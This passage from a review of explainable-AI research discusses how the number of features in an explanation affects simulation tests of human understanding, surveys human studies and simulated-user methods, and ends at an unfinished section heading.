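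The study had 173 participants in seven groups, and each person worked through 20 training reviews and 10 test reviews. For each review, they first guessed the model's answer, then edited the text to make the model less confident without changing its description of the stay. They could watch the model's confidence change as they typed. Most groups saw highlights on the words that influenced the model's answer, but only during training. Each person tried about seven or eight edits per review and so saw the model's answers to about 225 different texts.

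Some groups had the linear model, and others had a classifier built on BERT, an early language model from Google. Each BERT group saw one of four kinds of explanation. Two were standard feature attributions, LIME and integrated gradients. For the other two, the researchers trained a linear model to imitate BERT and highlighted words according to the imitation's weights. One of these two also included a list of the imitation's 40 most important words, 20 for genuine reviews and 20 for fake ones.

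| Model and explanation | Simulation accuracy | Fall in the model's confidence during the test | Answers changed during the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, no explanation | 53.1% | 5.9 points | 15.0% |
| Linear, word weights | 54.5% | 8.9 points | 16.0% |
| BERT, no explanation | 57.1% | 9.2 points | 12.4% |
| BERT, LIME | 56.4% | 6.1 points | 7.7% |
| BERT, integrated gradients | 56.6% | 10.4 points | 13.6% |
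| BERT, weights from the imitation | 60.5% | 14.9 points | 21.3% |
| BERT, weights and 40 words | 55.7% | 23.6 points | 31.6% |

No explanation significantly improved people's guesses, not even the weights of the linear model, which many researchers would call interpretable without further explanation. Random guessing would have been right about 50 percent of the time.

One likely reason is that people had to guess before seeing any highlights, so they could use only what they remembered from earlier reviews. A hotel review contains dozens of words that each push the total up or down, far more than working memory can hold. In the earlier calculation, adding up only four of 64 equally important contributions gave 58 percent agreement, which is not far from what these participants achieved. But the weights in a real text model are less even, and Arora and colleagues did not vary the vocabulary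 size, so their study can't show how much of the difficulty came from the number of words.

People who had the list of 40 words were no better at guessing BERT's answer than people without an explanation, but they were better at editing reviews to change it. They changed the answer on 31.6 percent of the test reviews, compared with 12.4 percent for those without an explanation, and about one in five of their edits used a word from the list.

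A person who knows only a few of the words that the model treats as suspicious can lower its confidence by removing them, but to predict its answer they also need to know roughly how everything else in the review adds up. Arora and colleagues make a similar point, and recommend editing tasks because these can reveal partial understanding that simulation accuracy misses.

For the linear model, the benefit is less certain. The researchers describe the extra fall in confidence of about 3 points as statistically significant, but their 95 percent interval runs from −0.2 to 6.0, so there may have been no effect. Highlights clearly helped while people could see them. During training, the group with word weights changed the linear model's answer on 36.7 percent of reviews, compared with 8.2 percent for the group without them.

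### Twenty concepts for a language model

An explanation can group words into concepts instead of listing thousands of word weights. *Enhancing the Comprehensibility of Text Explanations via Unsupervised Concept Discovery* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared four methods that do this for classifiers built on RoBERTa, a relative of BERT. Each method found 20 concepts without human labels. People then predicted the classifier's output for beer reviews and news articles while viewing the explanation.

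| Explanation | Beer reviews | News articles |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81% | 71% |
| Concept-Shap | 83% | 78% |
| ProtoTEx | 95% | 78% |
| Cockatiel | 97% | 83% |
| ECO-Concept (Sun and colleagues' own method) | 98% | 87% |

In Sun and colleagues' study, people predicted the output more accurately with every kind of explanation than without one, though part of this gain may come from explanations that give away the answer. Arora and colleagues found no such gain, but their participants had to predict without an explanation on the screen.

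All four methods used the same number of concepts, so that number can't explain the differences between them. The clarity of the concepts doesn't explain the results for beer reviews very well either. People were much more accurate with ProtoTEx than with Concept-Shap, even though only 20 percent of ProtoTEx's concepts had an identifiable meaning, compared with 35 percent of Concept-Shap's. They may have been able to see which answer an explanation supported without understanding most of the 20 concepts.

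People can also become less confident as they become more accurate. For beer reviews, average confidence fell from 4.52 without an explanation to 4.13 with Cockatiel, while accuracy rose from 81 to 97 percent.

Sun and colleagues did not test people with different numbers of concepts, and RoBERTa is far smaller than the language models behind today's chatbots, so we can't infer from their results how well people would cope with the much longer lists of internal features that researchers can extract from those models.

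### Whether every pixel counts as a dimension

A heatmap for an image 224 pixels wide and 224 pixels high contains 50,176 scores. People can still use it because they don't treat each score as a separate explanation dimension. For example, they see a bright patch over a dog's ears as a single region, which memory can handle as one chunk.

*What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2022), a study with 1,150 participants, found that people can learn from heatmaps on some tasks but not others. In each of three rounds, participants studied five images with a model's answers and heatmaps, then predicted its answers for seven new images without heatmaps. They could look back at the training examples during the tests, which reduced the need to remember them.

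The researchers used three pairs of categories. A model that told huskies from wolves had learned to look at the background, such as snow or grass, instead of the animal. Another model sorted leaves from two plant families that are hard to tell apart by shape. The third distinguished kit foxes from red foxes and often got them wrong. There were about 30 people for each combination of task and heatmap. Averaged over the three tests, simulation accuracy for three of the six heatmap methods was:

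| Heatmap | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62% | 75% | 60% |
| Grad-CAM | 82% | 83% | 54% |
| SmoothGrad | 74% | 85% | 56% |
| Saliency | 66% | 85% | 60% |

Grad-CAM and SmoothGrad significantly helped people predict the husky model, and SmoothGrad and Saliency helped with leaves. None of the six methods helped with foxes. A control group saw heatmaps unrelated to the model, which didn't help on any of the three tasks, so people must have learned something from the useful heatmaps beyond paying closer attention to the images.

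The number of pixels can't explain these differences, because people in each column saw heatmaps of the same kinds of images. Colin and colleagues therefore tried a better measure of visual complexity, the file size of each heatmap when saved as a JPEG. A heatmap with thousands of scattered dots makes a larger file than one with a few smooth patches.

For huskies and wolves, the simplest heatmaps were the most useful. Grad-CAM computes its scores on a coarse grid and stretches them over the image, and the resulting large, soft patches are enough to show that a model is using the snow. For leaves, there was no clear relationship between complexity and usefulness. Finer heatmaps may be worth the extra complexity there because the clues include small details such as veins and leaf edges. Complexity doesn't explain the failure with foxes, since those heatmaps were no more complex than the others.

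Colin and colleagues think the foxes were difficult because a heatmap shows which parts of an image influenced the model, but not which properties of those parts mattered. If the model relies on the ears of both kinds of fox, a person still has to work out what about the ears distinguishes them. To test this idea, they used a program that estimates how similar two images look to people to compare the highlighted regions of the two categories in each task. Heatmaps were less useful in tasks where these regions looked more alike, and the regions were very similar for foxes. But there were only three tasks, so some other difference between them could be responsible.

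The experiment by Baer and colleagues supports the same explanation, since some people did little better than chance even with perfectly placed heatmaps.

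## How the number of dimensions changes what a simulation test measures

The results of these experiments differ partly because of the tests. A longer explanation may belong to a more accurate model, reveal more of the answer, leave more cases untested or cause more participants to quit. Any of these can change simulation accuracy even if people understand the model equally well.

### A test with four controls

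Hase and Bansal designed their 2020 experiment to remove some of these problems. It had four controls:

- In the forward test, people made predictions about inputs whose explanations they had not seen.
- They first made the same predictions without having seen any explanations, which gave a baseline.
- The model was right on half of the test items and wrong on the other half.
- People had to answer every item.

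A study that varies the number of features needs a baseline that measures how well people predict the model without an explanation. Suppose people match a four-feature model 80 percent of the time without an explanation and 90 percent with one. With a 32-feature model, they score 55 percent without an explanation and 75 percent with one. Accuracy with the explanation is 15 points lower for the larger model, but the explanation improves accuracy by 20 points instead of 10. A researcher who tested only people with explanations would miss this larger improvement.

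Forcing people to answer matters most for explanations made of rules. Suppose each condition in a rule holds for half of all inputs, independently of the others. A rule with one condition then applies to half the inputs, a rule with three to an eighth, and a rule with five to about 3 percent. People can score 100 percent with any of these rules if they may skip the inputs the rule doesn't apply to. If they have to guess on those inputs instead, they score 75, 56 and 52 percent.

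The participants were 32 undergraduates who had taken computer science or statistics. Some did a second test, and the experiment collected 2,166 responses in total. Besides LIME, it included four explanation methods. Anchor gives a rule that makes the model's answer very likely. The prototype method compares the input with a typical example, and the decision boundary method edits the input step by step until the model's answer changes. The composite method combines the other four. The table shows the change in accuracy in percentage points, with 95 percent margins of error.

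| Explanation | Movie reviews | Personal records |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | +1.0 (± 9.6) | +11.3 (± 8.8) |
| Anchor | +1.7 (± 9.4) | +5.0 (± 8.6) |
| Prototype | +3.7 (± 9.7) | +1.7 (± 10.1) |
| Decision boundary | −1.9 (± 13.3) | +5.3 (± 10.1) |
| Composite | +3.8 (± 11.1) | +0.3 (± 10.3) |

Only LIME's gain on personal records is statistically significant (*p* = 0.014). In ten independent comparisons, at least one *p*-value would be that low about 13 percent of the time even if no explanation had any effect, which weakens the evidence for that gain. The margins of error are wide enough that most of the other methods could have given useful gains. When Hase and Bansal grouped the results by type of test instead, prototypes helped on the counterfactual test (+9.5 points, *p* = 0.032) but not on the forward test.

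Practice probably had little effect on participants' second round of predictions. They saw the training examples twice, but their accuracy on the forward test rose by only 0.2 points on average across the five methods.

The experiment came closest to testing explanation length with the composite explanation, which gave people the most to read. People rated it among the best, but it produced no clear gain. Every LIME explanation had at most five features, so the results can't show whether three or ten would have worked better.

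### Guessing the truth

Chen, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding*, distinguish three things a person can understand: the correct answer for an input, the model's answer, and whether the model is wrong. In the 32 studies they reviewed, every measure of people's understanding concerned one of these three. A simulation test should measure how well people know the model's answer, but when the model is usually right, people can do well on the test by knowing the correct answer.

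Suppose a model with two possible outputs is right 90 percent of the time. A person who knows the subject, but nothing about the model, is right 95 percent of the time and always gives the answer they think is true. If the person and the model make mistakes independently, they agree when both are right or both are wrong:

agreement = 0.90 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.86

The person scores 86 percent on a simulation test with no understanding of the model.

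Adding features can inflate this score because larger models are often more accurate. If an eight-feature model is right 80 percent of the time and a 32-feature model is right 95 percent of the time, the same person's agreement rises from 77 to 90.5 percent, so people would seem to understand the larger model better. Showing more features can also help people work out the truth for themselves. The apartment experiments avoided both problems by giving everyone the same eight facts and using two models with matching predictions.

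On a balanced test, where the model is wrong on half of the items, the calculation becomes

agreement = 0.50 × 0.95 + 0.50 × 0.05 = 0.50

The result is 50 percent however much the person knows about the subject.

This assumes that the person and the model make independent mistakes. In practice, they may make mistakes on the same inputs. On a balanced test, someone who matches the model on 95 percent of the items it gets right and 40 percent of the items it gets wrong scores 67.5 percent, again without knowing anything about the model, so the test still needs a baseline. Poché and colleagues also recommend including extra model errors when programs take the place of people.

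Balancing also makes the test unlike ordinary use. Suppose a person matches the model on 80 percent of the items the model gets right and 40 percent of the items it gets wrong. They would score 60 percent on a balanced test. But if the model is right on 90 percent of ordinary inputs, they would match it on 76 percent of those inputs. Researchers can avoid this ambiguity by reporting separate match rates for the items the model gets right and the items it gets wrong.

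Yeung, Joshi and colleagues (2020) used a version of this approach in *Sequential Explanations with Mental Model-Based Policies*. Their model sorted images of two cursive Japanese characters. They told participants that the characters were moon and sun symbols so that nobody would connect them with Japanese. The test had twelve images, three for each combination of the model's answer and whether it was right. They scored the four groups separately and, in some conditions, chose the next explanation to address the group with the lowest score.

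Another way to prevent truth-guessing is to use a task where people have no idea what the truth is, such as recommending meals to aliens. The hotel reviews in the 2021 study by Arora and colleagues only partly meet this standard, because people can tell fake reviews from real ones about 60 percent of the time. The linear model was right 87.8 percent of the time, so someone who ignored it and simply judged whether each review was fake would agree with it about 58 percent of the time, if the person's mistakes were independent of the model's. The seven groups in the study scored between 53 and 61 percent, so truth-guessing could account for nearly all of their success.

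### Reading the answer off the explanation

Signed feature attributions create a different problem because their total reveals the model's answer. Hase and Bansal gave people the total as part of each LIME explanation. One explanation was for a review that described a film as "a cynical and serious look at teenage boys". The scores were:

| Part of the explanation | Contribution |
|---|---|
| Baseline | +0.54 |
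| "look" | +0.15 |
| "best" | +0.10 |
| "teenagers" | −0.08 |
| "they" | −0.12 |
| "cynical" | −0.18 |
| **Total** | **0.41** |

The total is below 0.5, so the model classified the review as negative.

Suppose an explanation has 30 features with meaningless names. Eighteen of them add 0.02 each, twelve subtract 0.01 each, and the baseline is 0.40. The total is 0.40 + 0.36 − 0.12 = 0.64, so the model's prediction is positive. A reader can work this out without knowing what any of the features are. The same addition works with 5 features or 300, and because each new case comes with its own scores, the reader never has to learn anything about the model.

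A longer list of bars gives the reader more chances to make a mistake. Someone who misreads one bar in a hundred reads 5 bars without an error 95 percent of the time, but 30 bars only 74 percent of the time. If accuracy falls as the list grows, the test may be measuring how carefully people add.

People also add up the weights of a linear model, but in doing so they carry out the model's own calculation. The same weights apply to every apartment, so a buyer can use them on an apartment that nobody has run through the model. To produce attributions, however, the researcher first has to run the model on the same case the participant is supposed to predict.

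*ConSim* (2025), which presents a way to test concept-based explanations, shows participants explanations while they are learning but removes them for the test. This avoids a problem described in *Evaluating Explanations* (2020). If researchers train one program to write explanations and another to use them, the first might learn to write a period for every positive example and a comma for every negative one. The second would then always predict correctly, even though the explanations contained no reasons.

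Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, tried to correct for this problem instead. They studied explanations written as sentences and had a language model make the predictions. For each item, it predicted the output from the input alone, from the explanation alone, and from both. If the explanation alone was enough, the researchers classified it as leaking. They then calculated

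gain = (1 if correct with both, otherwise 0) − (1 if correct with the input alone, otherwise 0)

and averaged the gains separately for leaking and non-leaking explanations. The final score is the midpoint of the two averages. Suppose 90 of 100 explanations leak and have an average gain of 0.30, while the other ten have an average gain of −0.10. The ordinary average is 0.26, but the adjusted score is 0.10.

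The correction is unreliable when almost every explanation leaks the answer, because the few that don't still determine half of the score. Hase and colleagues estimated that human-written explanations leaked the answer about 85 percent of the time in one dataset and 97 percent in another. A complete set of signed attributions always leaks the answer, so the non-leaking group would be empty. *Evaluating Explanations* also questions whether averaging the two groups solves the problem.

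A counterfactual question makes it harder to read the answer off the explanation. For the review above, Hase and Bansal changed "cynical" to "crass" and "serious" to "deliberate", and asked what the model would now predict. Participants could still see the explanation of the original review. Removing the −0.18 for "cynical" raises the total to 0.59, which would make the prediction positive, but "crass" may lower it again. The explanation has no score for "crass", so participants need some idea of how the model treats similar words.

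### Testing with and without the explanation on the screen

Removing the explanation before the test stops people from reading the answer off it, but makes the score depend on memory. Some of Hase and Bansal's participants said they had trouble remembering what they learned from the 16 training examples, which they could not consult during the test. To reduce this problem, Arora and colleagues gave participants one test review after every two training reviews. Even so, word weights helped people lower the linear model's confidence by an extra 13.8 points while they were on the screen, but by only about 3 points afterward.

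The number of dimensions can therefore have opposite effects depending on whether people can see the explanation during the test. When signed attributions are visible, accuracy may rise with each extra attribution, as it did in the simulations by Bin Rawshan and colleagues. When the explanation is removed, people have to remember each extra feature, so accuracy may fall. One study may therefore find that longer explanations help and another that they hurt, even if people learned the same amount in both.

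The right choice depends on how people will use the explanation. A loan officer who always has it on the screen needs to be able to read it but doesn't need to remember it. An engineer deciding whether to release a model has to anticipate cases that have not come up yet and so have no attributions to read.

### How much of a model 20 questions can cover

If every feature is a yes-or-no property, a model with *d* features has 2^*d* possible inputs. A test with 20 items soon covers almost none of them:

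| Features | Possible inputs | Largest share covered by 20 items | Pairs of features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16 | 100% | 6 |
| 8 | 256 | 7.8% | 28 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 0.002% | 190 |
| 32 | about 4.3 billion | 0.0000005% | 496 |

Researchers can estimate average accuracy even when a test covers few of the possible inputs. Twenty random items give an unbiased estimate whether there are 256 possible inputs or four billion, just as a poll can represent a large country by sampling a small share of its voters. If a person's true accuracy is 80 percent, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 20), or about 9 percentage points, for any number of features.

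A test of twenty random inputs can easily miss a misunderstanding that affects only a few inputs. Suppose a person is wrong about what the model does when three particular features are all present, which happens in one input out of eight. The test will miss this mistake about 7 percent of the time, or 53 percent of the time if the mistake involves five features. The number of such combinations grows quickly with the number of features, and a person can misunderstand several of them and still get a high score.

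A researcher doesn't have to test every case if the model follows a simple additive rule. When each feature adds a fixed amount to a numerical output, *d* weights and a baseline describe the whole model, which is nine numbers for eight features. The researcher can ask for the output when no features are present and when each feature is present alone. Someone who answers these nine questions correctly and knows that the effects add up can work out the other 247 cases. If the model gives only yes-or-no answers, the researcher has to ask more questions, because each answer shows only which side of the cut-off the total is on.

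The person also has to think of the model as additive. A participant who believes that a balcony counts double in an apartment with a view could answer all nine questions correctly and still mispredict every apartment that has both features. If pairs of features do interact, each pair needs its own number, which brings the total to 37 numbers for eight features and 529 for 32.

It takes surprisingly few items to include every pair of features in all four combinations of present and absent. According to a formula in *Combinatorial Aspects of Covering Arrays*, *N* items can do this for up to

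*k* = C(*N* − 1, ⌈*N*/2⌉)

features, where C(*n*, *r*) is the number of ways to choose *r* things from *n* and ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. Eight items are enough for C(7, 4) = 35 features. However, with 32 features each item contains 496 pairs at once, so a wrong answer doesn't show which pair the person misunderstood. To find out, the researcher has to change two features at a time and keep the others fixed.

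With very few features, people can memorize the answers instead of learning how the model works. *Towards Balancing Preference and Performance through Adaptive Personalized Explainability* (2025) reports a similar problem in a study of whether people could recognize a digital assistant's mistakes. A few participants found it easier to memorize all the correct explanations than to learn the rule for spotting incorrect ones. The researchers then increased the number of possible language explanations from 6 to 47, although a pilot study with 12 people found no significant change in the results. In a test that compares four features with 32, people might memorize the answers for four but have to reason about the model for 32.

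### When accuracy hides the difficulty

People can often stay accurate on a harder explanation by spending more time on it. In the photograph study by Ramaswamy and colleagues, people took more than twice as long with 32 concepts as with eight, while their accuracy hardly changed. *Quantifying the benefits of using decision models* points out that neither speed nor accuracy alone measures ability, because people differ in how much of one they give up for the other.

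Response time can't replace accuracy as the measure. *Low and Variable Correlation Between Reaction Time Costs and Accuracy Costs* finds that the people who slow down most on a harder task don't reliably make the most extra mistakes. A longer explanation is probably harder if people are both slower and less accurate with it, but if they are slower and more accurate, they may just be taking more care.

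Dropout can even make a harder explanation look easier. Suppose 100 people test a short explanation, and half of them score 90 percent and half score 60 percent, for an average of 75. With a long explanation, the stronger half would score 85 percent and the weaker half 52 percent, but 40 of the weaker participants quit. The average among the remaining 60 is

(50 × 85 + 10 × 52) ÷ 60 = 79.5 percent

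Accuracy seems to have risen by 4.5 points, even though everyone does worse with the long explanation. If the researchers score the 40 people who quit as if they had guessed, the average falls to 67.7 percent.

Excluding participants can have the same effect, as in the slider experiment by Ross and colleagues. Losing participants is common in this research. Some of Hase and Bansal's participants left early, and Yeung and colleagues report that 488 people took part "fully or partially". Readers can interpret a comparison between short and long explanations only if researchers report how many people started and finished in each group.

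### The narrow range of features tested

The main simulation studies on tabular data used two to eight features. The apartment experiments compared two with eight, and *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models* used two, three and five. Bin Rawshan and colleagues used five in the CoAX study, and *Rules or Weights?*, by the same team, used six. Dinu and colleagues showed people up to 19 features, but asked them which of two models was more accurate, not what either would predict.

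These results don't support linear extrapolation to larger models. In the first apartment experiment, going from two visible weights to eight raised the average error from $132,000 to $261,000, or about $21,500 per feature. At that rate, people shown 32 weights would be off by about $777,000. But people who saw no weights for the eight-feature model were off by only $239,000, so a reader overwhelmed by 32 weights could probably do much better by ignoring them. The error should therefore level off at some number of features, but nobody has tested enough features to find out where.

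*Overlooked and Underutilized* (2026), a review of methods that explain predictions from tabular data by showing typical examples, says that researchers still need to test how explanation size affects people's performance and response time. It describes the hoped-for result as a version of Miller's "seven, plus or minus two" for tabular data. A single number is unlikely to be enough, because the limit would depend on whether the examples stay visible and whether people have to compare them with one another.

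### An experiment to isolate the number of dimensions

A better experiment would compare several numbers of features, such as 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32, while keeping the model's answer to each test item, and its distance from the cut-off, the same. One way is to fix each item's total and then divide it among the features, so a total of +1.2 could come from two large contributions or 32 small ones. If the features have made-up names and half of the answers are "yes", people can't do well by guessing the real-world outcome or always giving the same answer.

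Participants would see all the weights, so the explanation would be perfectly faithful at every length. This matters because faithfulness can change accuracy by itself. When Baer and colleagues kept the number of dimensions fixed and reduced the overlap between their heatmaps and the correct region from 100 percent to 85, 70 and 55 percent, average accuracy fell from 0.69 to 0.63, 0.54 and 0.53.

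An unfaithful explanation can also mislead someone who understands it perfectly. For one movie review in Hase and Bansal's experiment, LIME gave each of the five words it selected a weight smaller than 0.04, compared with a baseline of 0.91. Someone who trusted those weights would have expected the model's answer to stay the same when three of the words were replaced, but it changed.

At each level, one group would study examples with the weights and another would study the same examples without them. The researchers would test people with the weights on the screen and again after removing them, and record time, confidence and dropout. They should also repeat the experiment with a few dominant weights, because people can safely ignore most features if only a few matter.

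The results could help show how people combine the features. If people add the same four contributions every time, the earlier formula predicts perfect accuracy up to four features, then 75, 67 and 62 percent at 8, 16 and 32 features. If they count positive and negative contributions instead, accuracy should stay near 79 percent for long lists. These strategies would be much harder to tell apart if the test used only two different numbers of features.

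Such an experiment would need many participants. Baer and colleagues had about 50 people per group, and their comparison of perfect heatmaps with 85 percent overlap was inconclusive, partly because scores varied more than they had expected. If scores varied as much as in their perfect-heatmap group, an experiment would need about 90 people per group for an 80 percent chance of detecting a ten-point difference between two groups. Detecting a ten-point difference between two levels in how much the explanation helps would take about 180 people per group, or 1,800 for ten groups. Having each person make predictions before and after seeing the explanation could reduce this number.

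Finally, the experiment should include a version of the model with interactions, and questions about features both separately and together. Suppose a balcony adds $50,000 to an apartment's price and a view adds $100,000, but the two together add $250,000. A participant who knows only the separate effects will answer both single-feature questions correctly, but will predict $150,000 for the combination, which is $100,000 too low.

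## Software agents in place of human participants

Testing explanations of five lengths on 1,800 people would be expensive, and every new explanation method would require more participants. Programs that take the participants' place, called simulated users, are much cheaper. Some are small models that researchers train for a single test, and others are general-purpose language models.

A simulated user can show that an explanation contains the information needed to answer a question, but not that a person could extract it. This difference is likely to matter more as explanations get longer.

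### Training an agent to answer the user's question

Chen, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation*, introduced a method called SimEvals for screening explanations before a human study. They call the simulated user an agent. In one of their tests, a model sets the price of a piece of furniture, and the question is whether making the piece longer would raise its price. The method works as follows:

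1. Choose the question and define the right answer. Here it is "yes" if the model's price rises when the length increases slightly.
2. Generate many cases and turn everything a participant would see into numbers. An item with height 112, length 118, importance scores of −8.3 and 6.3, and a price of $28 becomes the list (112, 118, −8.3, 6.3, 28).
3. Train the agent on cases with the right answers, much as a person would practice with feedback.
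4. Test the agent on new cases and record how many it gets right.

The researcher repeats this with a separate agent for each explanation method, and with one agent that gets no explanation. If accuracy is much higher with an explanation than without it, the explanation contains useful information.

A feature attribution adds one number per feature, so a participant judging an apartment with thirty features is given thirty feature values and thirty attributions. A software agent receives all sixty numbers at once and doesn't lose its place or get tired, as a human participant might.

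### How well the agents matched people

Chen and colleagues compared agents with people on three tasks. For forward simulation, they used Hase and Bansal's earlier results on personal records. They ran new human studies for the furniture question and for a task in which participants tried to detect an error in a model's training data. Each new study had 80 Mechanical Turk workers, 20 per condition, who answered 15 practice questions and 15 test questions.

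In the furniture task, every item had its own pricing model, so an agent couldn't rely on memorizing where one model's prices rose and fell. In the data task, the error was that some people's ages had been replaced with the average age. The agent received 1,000 records at a time with their explanations, while human participants saw the same information as scatter plots, one for each of 11 attributes.

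| Task and explanation | Agent | People |
|---|---|---|
| Forward simulation, LIME | 100% | 82% |
| Forward simulation, Anchor | 94% | 76% |
| Forward simulation, none | 89% | 71% |
| Furniture, LIME | 99.7% | 69% |
| Furniture, SHAP | 65% | 41% |
| Furniture, GAM | 64% | 46% |
| Furniture, none | 60% | 49% |
| Data error, SHAP | 100% | 67% |
| Data error, GAM | 100% | 64% |
| Data error, LIME | 76% | 48% |
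| Data error, predictions only | 67% | 41% |

GAM stands for generalized additive model, a type that includes the earlier bike-rental model and provides its own contribution scores.

The explanations that were clearly best for the agents were also best for people. In the furniture task, the sign of LIME's weight for length usually gives the answer. A SHAP score instead measures how much the item's current length contributes to its price, so it can be positive even if making the item longer would lower the price.

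The forward simulation results are weaker evidence of agreement. Unlike Hase and Bansal's participants, the agents saw an explanation of each forward test case, and LIME's explanations included the model's prediction, which the agents could learn to copy. When the agent saw only the LIME weights, its accuracy fell from 100 to 96 percent. The human figures also combine forward and counterfactual tests, while the agents did only forward simulation.

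An agent's low score doesn't prove that an explanation lacks the information needed, because the agent may be unable to learn from it. Chen and colleagues repeated the furniture test with an agent made of decision trees. With LIME, it scored 48 percent after 16 training cases and 99.6 percent after 64. A researcher who stopped at 16 would have rejected LIME, the only explanation that helped people. The people had just 15 practice cases.

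### Why extra dimensions can help an agent and burden a person

Even with two features, people were about 30 points less accurate than the agent when both had LIME. Only some participants learned how to use the scores. In a pilot study, Chen and colleagues gave a fuller definition of the scores, and many participants thought it meant that longer items cost more whenever length had a positive score. An agent that learns only from numbers and answers can't misread a definition in this way.

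The pilots also showed that people struggled with the furniture task when items had three or more features, so the final version had only two. The data-error study had more attributes, but the error affected only age, so a participant who found the right plot could ignore the other ten.

Chen and colleagues warn that a more complex explanation may help an agent, if it has enough data and the added dimensions contain useful information, but may make a person do worse. They suggest discounting the agent's accuracy when an explanation is high-dimensional. They don't say by how much, and a study with two features can't show how large the discount should be.

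A software agent can rank two explanations in the opposite order from people. In the earlier example, a model adds 64 independent, equally important contributions, and a person can add only four numbers. One explanation lists all 64 contributions. Another leaves out 16 of them and combines the remaining 48 into four subtotals. An agent that learns to add agrees with the model 100 percent of the time with the full list. With the subtotals, its total has a correlation of √(48/64) = 0.87 with the model's, so it agrees 83 percent of the time. The person also agrees 83 percent of the time with the subtotals but only 58 percent with the full list, so a researcher who relied on the agent would choose the full list even though it is worse for people.

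One remedy is to give the simulated user human limits, such as forgetting and taking shortcuts, as Bin Rawshan and colleagues did in CoAX and CoXAM. However, fitting those limits requires data from real people.

### Agents and professional fraud analysts

Martin, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Case Study on Designing Evaluations of ML Explanations*, tried SimEvals on fraud review. In an earlier study, professional analysts had reviewed online purchases. For each purchase, they saw all 112 features, a model's fraud probability and, in some conditions, the six features that contributed most to that probability. They had to decide whether the purchase was fraudulent, not predict the model's output.

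The score was the share of possible revenue lost through wrong decisions:

regret = 1 − realized revenue ÷ possible revenue

If perfect decisions would earn $10,000 and an analyst's decisions earn $9,000, the regret is 0.10. Martin and colleagues trained agents on 1,000 purchases and tested them on 500.

| Explanation | Agents' regret | Analysts' regret |
|---|---|---|
| TreeInterpreter | 0.071 | 0.100 |
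| LIME | 0.103 | 0.116 |
| TreeSHAP | 0.081 | 0.097 |
| Model's probability only | 0.097 | 0.092 |

No explanation did significantly better than the model's probability alone, for either agents or analysts. Martin and colleagues count this as agreement, but two studies can both miss a difference if they have too little data. The 90 percent interval for the agent with LIME was 0.061 to 0.131, wide enough that a large effect could have gone undetected.

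They also compared the agents with analysts on individual purchases. They took pairs of purchases, one that an analyst had called fraudulent and one that the analyst had called legitimate, and measured how often the agent gave the first a higher fraud probability. Guessing would give 50 percent. The agents reached 68 to 73 percent, but the original fraud model, which never saw an explanation, reached 70 to 73 percent. The agents therefore revealed little about how analysts use explanations.

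With TreeInterpreter, the agents also didn't need most of the 112 features. An agent given only the model's probability and the six scores had a regret of 0.072, almost the same as an agent given everything. With LIME, removing the other information raised regret from 0.103 to 0.152. Martin and colleagues considered giving analysts the shorter display too, but interviews suggested that it might feel unnatural, because analysts consider many features about equally important when a purchase is legitimate. They recommend a human study before anyone adopts it.

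### Language models that can skip the explanation

A language model needs no training for a new test, because the researcher can describe the task in words. *ConSim* tested 24,560 experimental settings for about $7, using GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, as the simulated user. The simulated user read a description of the task, usually with concept-based explanations and examples of the tested model's answers, and then predicted that model's answers to new texts.

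The experiment included sets of 3 to 500 concepts, and large sets often gave the best results. To keep the prompts manageable, the researchers showed the language model only the concepts whose importance exceeded a threshold. The number of concepts in a set was therefore not the number of dimensions in the explanation, and the results don't show that the model could use 500 concepts at once.

Another advantage of a language model over a small trained agent is that it can already do many of the tasks. If the model under test sorts biographies by occupation, the simulated user can work out the occupation from the biography on its own. With real occupation names, explanations made no detectable difference to GPT-4o-mini's accuracy.

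Poché and colleagues studied this problem in 2026 with four language models of up to 15 billion parameters. Their shortest prompt contained only the task description and the class names. Another prompt added examples with the model's answers, and others also included concepts, word attributions or written reasons. None included an explanation of the text that the simulated user had to classify.

On several datasets, the smallest prompt was enough for accuracy above 70 percent, even though the model under test was wrong on half the items. To reach 70 percent, a simulated user must match at least 40 percent of the model's mistakes, since

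0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.7

It had seen no explanations and none of the model's answers, so it must have made many of the same mistakes independently. A biography that misleads the model about a person's occupation may easily mislead another program too.

Poché and colleagues propose a shortcut hypothesis that the simulated users mainly solve the original task and the explanations change their answers only slightly. Consistent with this, the simulated users mostly made the same predictions whichever prompt they received, and on one set of movie reviews they gave the true answer nearly every time with every prompt. The quality of the concepts also seemed to matter little. In one test on medical occupations, one method explained "dentist" with dental terms, while another listed "Professor" and "Faculty" as evidence against it, but average accuracy was 71.2 percent with both.

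The hypothesis is plausible but unproven. Concepts and attributions gave small, statistically significant gains with one of the simulated users. Two others showed a similar pattern, and the fourth, Llama-3.1-8B, showed the reverse. Gains were clearest on a dataset with easily confused emotions such as anger and annoyance, where prior knowledge helps less. An explanation may also have little effect because it contains nothing new, rather than because the simulated user ignores it. Poché and colleagues say their results don't establish that the explanations went unused.

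A more direct test would replace each explanation with one that supports a different answer. If the predictions stayed the same, the simulated user could not be using the explanations. Researchers would also need to repeat the test with stronger models, since none of the four models reasoned step by step before answering.

### Hiding the class names

*ConSim* replaced the class names with labels such as "Class_0" so that the simulated user couldn't answer from its knowledge of occupations alone. Explanations then clearly improved accuracy, and three language models produced similar rankings of explanation methods.

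An explanation can score high just by revealing what the labels mean. Poché and colleagues tested this with a deliberately uninformative explanation that used the class names themselves as concepts. It connected "Class_0" with "surgeon", so the simulated user could pick out the surgeons without learning anything about how the model recognizes them. This explanation outscored every real concept method. Removing the word "surgeon" from explanations would not fix this, because "operating room" also reveals the class.

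Poché and colleagues recommend including this kind of uninformative explanation in every anonymized test so researchers can see how much of a score might come from decoding the labels. They also recommend using difficult or unfamiliar tasks and several simulated users. *ConSim* acknowledges there is no proof that people would rank the explanation methods in the same order as simulated users do.

### Attributions in words and the model's own reasons

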